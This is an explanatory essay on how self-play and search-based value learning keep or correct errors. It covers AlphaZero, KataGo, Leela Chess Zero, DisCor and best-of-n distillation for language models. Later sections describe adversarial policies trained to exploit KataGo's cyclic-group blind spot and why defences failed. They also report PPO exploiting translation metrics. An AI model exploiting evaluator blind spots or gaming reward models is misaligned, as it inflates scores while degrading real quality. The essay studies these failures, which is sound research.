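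The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The team chose the positions because earlier programs had misjudged them, so the set could not include mistakes that were new to AlphaZero or that nobody had noticed. A different program of similar strength would probably judge many of them correctly simply because it makes different mistakes. Even if the 100 positions had been a random sample of difficult ones, a program that misjudges 3% of difficult positions would get them all right about one time in twenty.

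It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on results. AlphaGo's earlier value networks had learned from game results too. The version that beat Lee Sedol used a value network trained on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and the team repeated this procedure several times. The later programs ran far more rounds, but they also dropped the human games and used a better network design. In the comparison on fixed data, the new design alone added more than 600 Elo points, before the gain from combining policy and value in one network. Some delusions may have disappeared because the new network could represent the board better. Silver gave the result in an interview and didn't report an experiment that changed only the value labels.

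A wider test measured how well value networks predicted the winners of professional games. Rating every position as even would give a mean squared error of 0.25. AlphaGo Zero's network had an error of 0.177 after three days of training, compared with 0.207 for a network of the same design trained on human games, so what it learned from the results of its own games carried over to other players' games. A larger version trained for 40 days was much stronger but had a slightly higher error of 0.180. This doesn't necessarily mean its judgement was worse, because the winner of a human game depends partly on mistakes that a stronger program wouldn't make.

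In AI Podcast Clips' *AlphaZero and Self Play*, Silver agrees that fixing one error can open up another. He argues that self-improvement must still lead to optimal play if the program can store a separate value for every state of the game. Go has about $10^{170}$ states, so a real network must share its weights between positions, and a change that corrects its value for one position can make its value for another less accurate. Silver also predicts that a version of AlphaZero with far more computing power would beat the existing one 100–0, as AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. Such a result would show progress, but the stronger program could still misjudge positions that neither program reaches.

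### Passing the search on to a language model

Self-Play Search Distillation, the 2026 method from Molfetta and colleagues, puts a loop of this kind at the start of a language model's training. The researchers used self-play to train a separate MuZero-family search program for each of four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The value targets were undiscounted game returns, so a win counted as much for an early move as for a late one. The runs did not search old positions again to produce fresh labels.

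The researchers then froze the programs and had them play from randomised openings, with 50 simulations per move. For each position, they recorded the chosen move, the main alternative and some of the continuations, and turned the record into a short written explanation. The search's values helped select what the explanation included. For example, it compares two moves only if the chosen one scored at least 0.05 higher or led to a better final result. The explanation omits the values themselves and mentions a win or loss only if replaying the moves reaches one.

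In the method that gave the best results, the language model writes its own answer and learns to match the word probabilities of a frozen teacher model that can see the search record. As a control, the researchers used the same method with moves from a simple rule-based bot that doesn't search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on 15 games it hadn't trained on and six mathematics benchmarks.

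| Training | Win rate on new games | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 24.1 |
| Direct imitation of the search records | 20% | 30.3 |
| Teacher with the rule-based bot's moves | 35% | 33.9 |
| Teacher with the search records | 45% | 36.6 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model also appeared with the rule-based bot. Search added 10 percentage points to the win rate and 2.7 points in mathematics. Most of the paper's win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests few test games, so the difference in win rate may be less certain than it looks. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, search records and the rule-based bot produced the same 50% win rate, and neither improved the mathematics average.

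The experiment shows that a language model can learn something useful from search, but it doesn't test whether the model also learns the search's mistakes. Replaying a record confirms that the moves are legal and the described positions are real, but not that the chosen move was the best one. Game results corrected the search programs while they were training, but the language model's own games never feed back into the records. Any error left in a frozen program therefore goes into the training data, and no later round of training removes it.

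## What if the value network learns from the search's own estimate instead of the result?

A game produces only one win or loss, but every search during the game produces an estimate of the position searched. Training the value network on those estimates gives it less noisy labels, but the estimates come largely from the network itself. Its errors then shrink only if actual wins and losses inform the search in some other way.

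### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 701 in 1952 and finished its first learning version in 1955. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) analyses the methods he published in 1959. The program searched ahead from the current position and used a weighted sum of board features to score the positions where the search stopped. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest. The resulting score for the current position was the "backed-up score".

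In the simpler of Samuel's two learning methods, the program stored each position with its backed-up score. If a later search stopped at a stored position, it used that score, which already contained the results of an earlier search, so the program in effect looked further ahead. In the other method, the program played many games against another version of itself. After each side had moved, it searched from the new position and changed its weights to move its score for the previous position towards the backed-up score. The backed-up scores were bootstrapped targets, because they came from the program's own scores.

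This rule did not depend on who won, because Samuel gave no reward for winning and the program did not treat finished games specially. Suppose the weighted sum gave every position a score of 5. Every search would return 5 and every label would match the current score, so training would find nothing to correct, even though the program couldn't tell a win from a loss. Samuel noticed this possibility. Sutton and Barto explain that this kind of learning makes an evaluator consistent with itself, but that something must also tie it to the true values.

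As a safeguard, Samuel fixed the weight of the most important feature, piece advantage, so that training could not change it. Piece advantage compared the number of pieces on each side, counting kings for more, and it is closely correlated with winning in checkers. Fixing its weight made useless evaluators less likely, but training could still cancel its effect. If one of the adjustable features rose and fell with piece advantage, a large enough negative weight on that feature would make the total constant again.

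Samuel's program got worse during long runs of self-play, so he set its largest weight to zero to start it improving again. He believed this moved the program out of a local optimum, a setting that no small change could improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that the evaluator may instead have become consistent but largely unrelated to winning, and Samuel's observation fits either explanation.

The program still learned to play at a "better-than-average" level, so labels from search can be useful when a fixed feature is a roughly correct guide. When it learned by changing weights, it played the middle game well but remained weak in openings and endgames. One would expect weak endgames without labels from finished games, although a weighted sum may simply have been a poor way to score endgames.

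### Two labels for the same position

AlphaZero ties its value network to real outcomes by training it on the game's result, $z$. Its search also produces $q$, the average of all the scores backed up to the current position, and developers of later programs tried using $q$ as the training label instead.

The network scores position X from the previous section at 0.6, but the position's true value is −0.4. Each result from X is +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.92, but the results average −0.4, so training on many of them pulls the score toward the true value. If no simulation goes deep enough to reach the danger, $q$ is 0.6, and training on $q$ leaves the score unchanged however often the program loses from X.

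Now suppose that 30% of the simulations reach later positions that the network correctly scores at −0.4, while the rest still return the network's score for X. The average is 0.3. After training lowers the score for X to 0.3, the next search gives 0.09. Each round removes 30% of the remaining error without using the result of any game played from X. But when the network is trained only on $q$, the accurate scores deeper in the tree originally come from finished games that the search reaches.

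A program can also train on a mixture, with a share $\lambda$ of $q$ and the remainder $z$. If $q$ merely repeats the network's score, each full round of training multiplies the error by $\lambda$. An equal mixture halves the error each time and also halves the noise from the result. This looks like a good bargain, but a search may add a bias of its own. Suppose $q$ always comes out higher than the network's current score by an amount $b$. The score $v$ stops changing when

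$$v=\lambda(v+b)+(1-\lambda)V^*,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v-V^*=\frac{\lambda b}{1-\lambda}$$

where $V^*$ is the true value. The table uses $b=0.05$ and the results from position X.

| Share of $q$ in the label | Noise from the result (standard deviation) | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | Grows by 0.05 per round until the score reaches its upper limit |

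Under these assumptions, a small bias in the search becomes a large error when the result has very little weight in the label. But real searches are more complicated, since their bias changes with the network and varies between positions.

### Experiments in chess and small board games

Developers at Oracle, a software company, tried training on $q$ in 2018. Leela Chess Zero, an open chess project modelled on AlphaZero, took up the idea that year. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, by Leela developer Cyanogenoid, compares training on $q$ to training a student network on a stronger teacher's outputs. The teacher here is the same network after it has searched 800 positions.

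Cyanogenoid's own experiments used a separate, fixed teacher and a set of existing chess games. The teacher had 40 blocks of layers and the student had 10. The table gives the losses for predicting moves, where lower is better.

| Network | Training labels | Move-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The games | 1.591 |
| Small | The large network's outputs | 1.546 |
| Large | The games | 1.496 |

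Learning from the teacher closed almost half the gap between the small network and the large one, and the loss for predicting results improved by a similar proportion. When the teacher was the same size as the student, the student learned faster at first but ended up about equal or slightly worse. So the final gain seems to have come from the teacher's greater strength rather than from smoother labels alone. A search can supply that extra strength, but because the teacher never changed, these experiments couldn't show whether errors would build up when a network keeps training on its own searches.

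Cyanogenoid credits Oracle's team with the advice to average the search's estimate, $q$, with the game's result, $z$, so that $q$ would not enter "a positive feedback loop to nonsensical values". The average would also limit mistakes caused by searches that stop too early. Cyanogenoid recommended that Leela's developers prioritize combining $q$ with $z$. AlphaZero and MuZero were more conservative and trained their value networks only on game results in board games.

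A mixture can also soften the effect of a late blunder, which $z$ passes back to every earlier position. *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm* (Clausen, Reichhuber et al., 2021) credits Young (2019) with proposing the mixture for this reason, but the paper's own Connect Four program does not include it. The program instead reduces noise by averaging the labels whenever a position recurs, with a weight of 0.8 on the new label and 0.2 on the previous average. If the results are independent, this eventually lowers the variance of the labels by a third without using the evaluator's estimates. The method works best in small games, where positions recur often.

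Results are also biased, because AlphaZero's exploratory moves affect who wins its training games, while in a tournament it plays only its preferred moves. Suppose one line of play always wins when the program plays its preferred moves, but exploratory moves turn it into a loss in 20% of training games. On the scale from −1 to +1, results give this line a value of 0.6. A safer line that wins 90% of games in either case gets 0.8, so the network learns to rate it higher even though it is worse in a tournament. More data won't fix this, because the results are accurate for a player that explores.

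*Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, 2021) tested alternatives to $z$, including $q$ and a "greedy" label, which follows the most visited moves down the search tree and takes the value at the end of that line. In Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game of racing pieces across a board, both labels gave faster training and stronger play than $z$. In a very small problem with a separate stored value for each state, the greedy label led to the best policy, while $z$ did not. An earlier version of the paper reports that the other labels, including $q$, also failed there. The search average also includes exploratory moves, some of which turn out to be bad.

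In that earlier version, Willemsen and colleagues call the bias from exploration permanent and the bias from bootstrapping a temporary effect of the network's starting values. In the example of position X, the bootstrapping bias was temporary whenever part of the tree was accurate. It may last much longer with a neural network that shares its weights between states.

### When more visits make the score worse

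*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) studies this problem in Q-learning, whose labels include an estimate of the next state's value. It introduces the term "corrective feedback" for how a program can fix its errors by acting on them.

They start with a contextual bandit, where the program sees a situation, makes one choice and receives its reward at once. Trying an overrated choice therefore corrects its score, just as losing games corrects AlphaZero's overrated positions. With a bootstrapped label, the program still visits the state it overrates, but the label may contain the same mistake.

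A visit can even damage an accurate score. Suppose state A has the correct score of 0.5 and leads, with no reward or discount, to state B, whose true value is also 0.5 but whose score is 0.9. A's label is then 0.9. If each visit moves A's score halfway to its label, the score rises to 0.7 and then to 0.8. A's error has grown from zero to 0.3, and further visits will increase it until something corrects B's score.

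To measure this, Kumar and colleagues used small problems in which they could calculate the optimal values $Q^*$. They defined the value error after round $k$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_k=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\,|Q_k(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|\,\big]$$

where $Q_k$ is the evaluator's score and $d^{\pi_k}$ gives the share of time that the current policy spends on each state and action. This measure counts underrated actions as well as overrated ones. It also differs from the training loss, which compares scores with their labels and can be close to zero even when both are wrong.

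The main experiment compared a run trained on true values in a bandit with a run trained on bootstrapped labels in a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers gave the algorithm every possible transition, weighted by how often the current policy would visit it, so poor exploration and unlucky samples couldn't explain a failure. After each round, they measured the cosine similarity between how often the policy visited each state and how much the error there grew. A positive number means that error tended to grow in the states the policy visited most.

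With true labels, the similarity was negative until the values converged at about round 25, then stayed around zero. With bootstrapped labels, it was positive for long periods, and the policy performed poorly. This is a correlation between visits and growing error in two runs on different problems, so it can't prove that visits caused all the growth. But it is consistent with the mechanism in the example of states A and B.

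In other runs on the grid, training only on the current policy's visits reduced the error quickly at first, but the error then got stuck well above zero, even though the network could represent better values. Training on a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies, got stuck less often but was unstable. Even after the policy had become nearly optimal, the error sometimes jumped and performance fell.

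### A tree with seven states

Kumar and colleagues explain these failures with a small tree. A root state leads to two middle states, each of which leads to two final states, or leaves. At every state, the program chooses left or right. The choice at a leaf brings a reward and ends the episode, so leaves are the only states whose labels contain no estimate of a later value.

Every episode passes through the root. If the program chooses at random, it visits each middle state in half the episodes and each leaf in a quarter. Training therefore gives the most weight to the root, whose label depends on two levels of estimates below it, and the least weight to each leaf, whose label is exact. A policy that strongly prefers one side visits some leaves even less often.

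A table with a separate entry for each state would still end up correct. Once the leaves had the right values, the middle states would learn from them, and the root would then learn from the middle states. But the evaluator in the example shares its weights within two groups of states, so an update to one state changes the scores of others in its group. Training on an incorrect label higher in the tree can therefore make a correct leaf score wrong. That leaf then produces another bad label for the state above it, and the values may never settle.

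The order of training makes a large difference, even with the same rewards. Training that starts at the leaves and moves upwards uses very few incorrect labels and needs only a few rounds. Unlike Samuel's program, which had no label for winning, training here has access to the true rewards throughout. Learning can still fail because training concentrates on the labels that depend least directly on those rewards.

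### A lower bound and its conditions

The paper also presents a theorem about larger trees, which have $H$ levels, about $2^H$ states and two actions per state. Only one action at one leaf earns a reward. The evaluator is a weighted sum of features that can represent the optimal values almost exactly, and each round fits it to the labels as closely as possible, using all the transitions. By the theorem, if the algorithm weights its data by the current policy's visits, or by those of all past policies, it needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds to converge, if it converges at all. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

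With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=1{,}000$, that expression is about 23,000. Kumar and colleagues also include a minimum probability of 1% for each action, which raises it to about half a billion. They give the order of magnitude as $10^9$. Such a tree would have $2^{1000}$ states. Board-game programs usually don't discount wins and losses, and with $\gamma=1$ the expression equals 1, which doesn't indicate how slowly they learn.

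The printed proof also appears to have a gap. It assumes that one update can barely change the evaluator's weights if the policy rarely visits the rewarded leaf. But a table meets the conditions used at that step, and fitting it exactly would give even a rarely visited leaf its full reward in one update. The argument would therefore rule out fast learning in a table, even though the correct values need only about $H$ rounds to travel up the tree. The theorem may still hold for evaluators that must share weights between states. Until someone repairs the proof, the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

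### Giving more weight to reliable labels

DisCor, the algorithm in the paper, keeps the bootstrapped labels but changes how much each one counts. A second network estimates how wrong the evaluator is at each state and action. The weight of a training example is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\hat\Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\hat\Delta(s',a')$ is the estimated error at the next state and action, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so the label gets full weight. As the values there become accurate, the weights of the examples just before them rise. This roughly reproduces the upward order in the tree. The error estimates are bootstrapped too, and in the grid problems a version that used the true errors performed somewhat better.

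On a set of ten robot tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than the standard algorithm it modified. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and the standard algorithm on three. Results were close on common simulated-movement tasks that existing methods already handled well. DisCor's advantage was clearer when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. This suggests that missing corrective feedback matters most when the true signal is weak or hard to learn from.

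A common alternative, giving priority to the examples with the largest gap between score and label, did badly on the robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues argue that a large gap may mean the label is wrong, in which case extra training on it spreads the error. An older method, used in DQN, keeps a frozen copy of the evaluator to produce labels and replaces it after a set number of updates. Sutton and Barto report that this improved play significantly on five Atari games. The frozen copy stops the labels from shifting at every update, but each new copy contains the evaluator's remaining errors.

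Putting more real rewards into the label doesn't always help either. Kumar and colleagues tested labels that add up three steps of reward, then use an estimate for the rest. In Breakout, DisCor scored 175 with ordinary one-step labels and 47 with three-step labels, while in Pong the longer labels raised its score from 17 to 19. The Breakout score may have dropped because the stored rewards came from older policies, whose later moves the current policy would no longer make.

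Later board-game experiments limit how far these findings apply to search. Willemsen and colleagues found that labels from search worked better than game results, even though such labels are bootstrapped. A search looks much further ahead than a one-step label and can reach finished games. Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so many searches will reach the end of the game. Early in a game of Go, almost every simulation stops at a position that only the network can score, so $q$ can correct an error in the opening only if the network judges the positions a few moves later more accurately.

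## Which errors survive self-play although every game is scored correctly?

Training on real game results keeps a value network from learning its own estimates, but a result can correct an error only if some game tests it. An error can survive in three ways. The program may never reach the positions it misjudges. It may underrate a good move, so the search avoids it and no game tests its value. Or both players may misjudge a position in the same way, so the side that should lose keeps winning.

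### How an error escapes correction

A value network scores every legal position, including kinds that never came up in its training games. It can only extrapolate to those from more ordinary positions. It is little more reliable on rare positions, because correcting errors there barely lowers the average training loss. If the network predicts a certain win for the losing side in one game out of 1,000, each of those errors has a square of 4 on the scale from −1 to +1, but together they add only 0.004 to the average loss.

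A famous Go problem shows how badly such extrapolation can fail. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection from the early 1700s, contains a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture immediately, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, Wu, calls a normally trained program "basically hopeless" on this problem. He then trained KataGo by the same method as before, but started every game from the problem's position. About halfway through a week of training, it began to find interesting moves that he hadn't seen in earlier analyses.

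A common position can also contain a good move that almost no game tests. Suppose move A has a score of 0.6. Move B is worth 0.9, but the network scores it and the positions that follow it at 0.2, and the policy gives it a probability of 5%. With 1,600 simulations and an exploration weight of 1.25, B receives about five visits under the MuZero selection formula given earlier. The program then plays B in about one of every 320 games from that position if it chooses moves in proportion to their visits, and never if it always plays the most visited move. Training moves the policy's probability for B towards its 0.3% share of the visits, and at that probability the formula gives B no visits. Random noise can raise the probability again, but even at 25%, B would receive fewer than 30 of the 1,600 visits.

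When both players share a blind spot, the program plays the misjudged position, but the results don't correct its score. Suppose White can always win from a certain position with one precise sequence, but finds it in only 5 games out of 100. Black wins the other 95, so training moves Black's estimated chance of winning to 0.95, although it would be zero against a perfect opponent. More games only reinforce that estimate, because it accurately predicts the results between these two players.

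White's five wins could start a correction. If the search reliably confirmed the winning sequence, the policy would learn to propose it, White would win more often, and Black's score would fall. But if the network also scores the positions after White's best move as good for Black, the search will usually drop that move. A shared blind spot can therefore last because the network also underrates the opponent's best reply.

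### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling its last *liberty* (an empty point next to the group). A cyclic group is a chain of stones that forms a closed loop, usually around enemy stones. KataGo often scores such a group as safe when the opponent can capture it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this error by training an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned by an AlphaZero-style method, but only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position they chose, but didn't need to see its weights. They trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary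 beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training, the new adversary learned to attack cyclic groups.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. For most of a typical game, KataGo predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger just one move before it loses the group.

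The strategy is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including games where he gave it a nine-stone head start.

In the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reported that three other AlphaZero-style programs (Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo) also massively misjudged cyclic groups in positions he tested. The error went unnoticed for years in several programs, so a test set of known errors, like Silver's "delusion" positions, would have missed it.

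### Why the results didn't correct it

Wu attributes the error to both rare data and the design of the network. KataGo was a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network can naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone along the chain. This works if the chain only branches, but if it forms a ring, the total can travel round and the network can count the same liberties again. In Wu's test positions, the error disappeared when he broke the ring but left the enemy stones surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

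He also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails on them would be correct more than 99.9% of the time, so learning a more complicated one would help little. But 0.1% of ten million games is 10,000, so KataGo had probably played some of these fights. Since the same network plays both sides, the player attacking the ring would usually misjudge it too and might not press the attack, which would make these fights even rarer and the error less likely to be corrected.

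*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a different error, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, Wu explained that similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the order of moves is different and the gift is harmless. When he changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. KataGo had seen the shape often, but very rarely in positions where the rule decided the outcome.

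### Three defences

The simplest defence is to start some self-play games from positions that the program misjudges. The program still plays both sides and the rules still decide the winner, so every label remains a real result. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. Within two months, Wu saw KataGo's predictions change dramatically for many of these positions. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to FAR.AI's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

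That defence did not hold when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further. It won 47% of games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later networks. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic one to the training data, but another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

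For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The corrective feedback worked as intended, and KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. Yet the final adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned cyclic attacks. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network.

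In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier adversaries but failed on new variations. This doesn't fit the prediction of a commenter in *Go has been un-solved*, who suggested that KataGo might forget old defences as it learned new ones, so that training would cycle. The variations look much alike to a human player, and the remedy is always to capture the group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring itself.

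The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. In a vision transformer, information can pass directly between distant parts of the board, so this network should have been much less vulnerable if Wu's explanation had been complete. It reached roughly top-human level at 32,768 visits per move, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of games to an adversary that the researchers had adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

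The new network also repeated a known mistake in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence. KataGo's developers had fixed that weakness with hand-made positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the transformer was not trained on those positions. So a fresh run with a different design developed two of the same weaknesses as KataGo.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
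|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Added positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
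| Nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares come from Tseng and colleagues and include the compute used for any earlier adversary that the attack built on. The transformer's share is high because its own training was short.

### Is the identical opponent to blame?

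Tseng and colleagues conjecture that self-play causes the error. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and reasons the same way may have little incentive to explore. It can then settle on a method of judging groups that works in games against itself but fails on rings. This would explain why programs with different designs make the same error.

The conjecture is plausible, but the researchers' experiments don't isolate the effect of self-play. The transformer run changed the design but kept self-play, so it shows only that the convolutional design isn't necessary for the error. The cause could still be self-play or a general weakness in how neural networks learn from rare cases, and the researchers allow for both. In their nine-round defence, KataGo played an opponent other than itself in 18% of its games and remained vulnerable, but each of those opponents used one narrow strategy,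 so they were far from a varied population. The researchers suggest training against many strategies at once, as programs for other games have done, but did not test this in Go.

Another option is to make self-play visit a wider range of positions. In *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) trained an additional policy to steer games towards positions where the apprentice policy and the search disagreed. They tested this and two other changes to the training data on fourteen board games and found minor improvements on average, with larger ones early in training in some games. They measured ordinary playing performance, so their results provide little evidence about rare errors. Looking for disagreement will also miss errors that the search and the apprentice share, such as when both prefer the same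 losing move.

### Checking a chess program against exact answers

Nobody has solved Go on a full board, so researchers usually find errors like KataGo's by beating it. Chess positions with up to seven pieces have been solved, and the results are stored in databases called endgame tablebases. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

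They compared a weak network, from soon after the start of training, with a much stronger one from the same run. Adding up their counts for 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these error rates:

| | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's first choice, no search | 10.0% | 0.23% |
| Search with 400 simulations | 0.83% | 0.0035% |

Training removed about 98% of the weak policy's mistakes. In three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made none. The remaining error rate, about one mistake in 29,000 positions, still leaves 714 positions that the program gets wrong in some of the simplest endgames in chess. The paper describes these networks as trained by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero, but it doesn't say whether Leela's developers also used tablebases to correct training labels. If they did, the improvement would be weaker evidence for self-play alone.

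The mistakes were more common in rarer kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the test positions were draws, and the strong policy erred in 2.0% of the draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found that errors were more common in the smaller groups. This fits the idea that errors survive where data is scarce. However, they counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in Leela's self-play games to future work. Some rare positions may also be harder, which could explain some of the errors.

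Several of their examples show a real program underrating a move. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39, and the search ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations. A self-play search of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used, would have chosen the draw. In another position, the program needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the winning pawn move. More search eventually corrected the choice in every example they examined, because it reached later positions that the network scored accurately.

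### How much do the surviving errors matter?

KataGo remains far stronger than human players in ordinary games, which shows that learning from results works, but its average performance can hide rare errors. If cyclic fights with an uncertain outcome occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, losing every one of those games would lower KataGo's overall win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on games between its own networks and warns that this may inflate them slightly. Those games won't expose a blind spot that the networks share. Such an error matters when an opponent, or any other process that selects for high scores, searches for positions that the network overrates.

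Defences do increase the compute an attack needs. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. Wang and colleagues also needed more compute for each percentage point of wins against the network with added positions than against the original. They think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the compute required. But errors can remain even when exploiting them takes more compute. The final adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the defender's compute. At equal search, the defended network lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, which suggests that the defence had made it weaker at ordinary Go.

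The best reply is that known errors shrink once the program plays from the positions where they occur. In the 2026 interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He had similar success on the small 9×9 board, where KataGo kept finding refutations of its own play. He trained a separate network for several months on games that began from many different 9×9 positions, including ones that the main network had misjudged. KataGo's release notes describe this network as much stronger on that board than the main networks, though Wu still found many lines with doubtful scores.

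Supplying positions doesn't help with errors that nobody has found. Wu calls the problem of cyclic groups "still unsolved", because the size of the ring, the liberties of each group and the state of the stones inside can combine in too many ways to list. An adversary needs only one combination that still works and tends to stop exploring once it finds one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, so the search for errors was the bottleneck.

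The newest networks may behave differently. KataGo's self-play began switching to transformers in August 2026, and its developers report that these are stronger and more efficient than the older models. Their announcements on the training site don't include a test against newly trained adversaries. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that the new ones solve the problem, though Tseng and colleagues had not ruled out that a much deeper transformer would.

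Self-play could in principle find these positions without help. In KataGo's case, the rules of Go gave correct results throughout, but an adversary or a human player outside the training loop had to find the positions first.

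## What happens when the best of many outputs is distilled against a fixed evaluator?

KataGo kept some errors even though the rules of Go gave it the correct result of every game. A language model trained by best-of-n distillation usually has no such results to learn from, and its frozen reward model keeps every error it started with. The damage from those errors depends on how far the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.

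### Sampling, filtering and repeating

The simplest version uses ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers, then samples from the new policy in the next round.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a variant to machine translation. In a "Grow" step, the policy writes many translations of each sentence, and a reward model called Metric X scores them. In the "Improve" steps, the policy trains only on translations that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and eventually 0.99. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so one Grow step supplies the data for several Improve steps. The data also include the original human translations, to keep the policy from drifting, but these must pass the same threshold, so good ones that Metric X scores too low are dropped.

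The table gives Metric X's average scores for German-to-English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |

These scores come from the same reward model that filtered the training data, so they would rise whether the policy was improving or exploiting that model's errors. Human raters did judge ReST's translations better than those of the model trained only on human translations, so at least part of the gain was real. But this doesn't show that quality kept rising with reward, because the translations could have peaked partway through training and still beaten the baseline at the end.

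The scores also showed signs of becoming less reliable as a measure of translation quality. When the researchers sampled 200 translations per sentence from a ReST policy and kept the best, the average reward reached the maximum, above the score of the human reference translations. Some of those translations may really have been better than the references, but a score at its maximum can't be used to distinguish further improvement from error. The researchers also saw PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, quickly learn to exploit two other translation metrics, BLEURT and BLEU, so that it could raise those scores while making the translations worse.

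### A reference that moves with the policy

BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, trains a policy to match the whole distribution of best-of-n answers instead of only imitating the winning ones. It gives equal weight to two training signals. The first, imitation, pushes the policy to cover all the answers best-of-n might produce. The second lowers the probability of answers that best-of-n would rarely select, which concentrates the policy on high-scoring answers. In a summarisation experiment, the combination matched the best-of-n distribution better than either signal alone.

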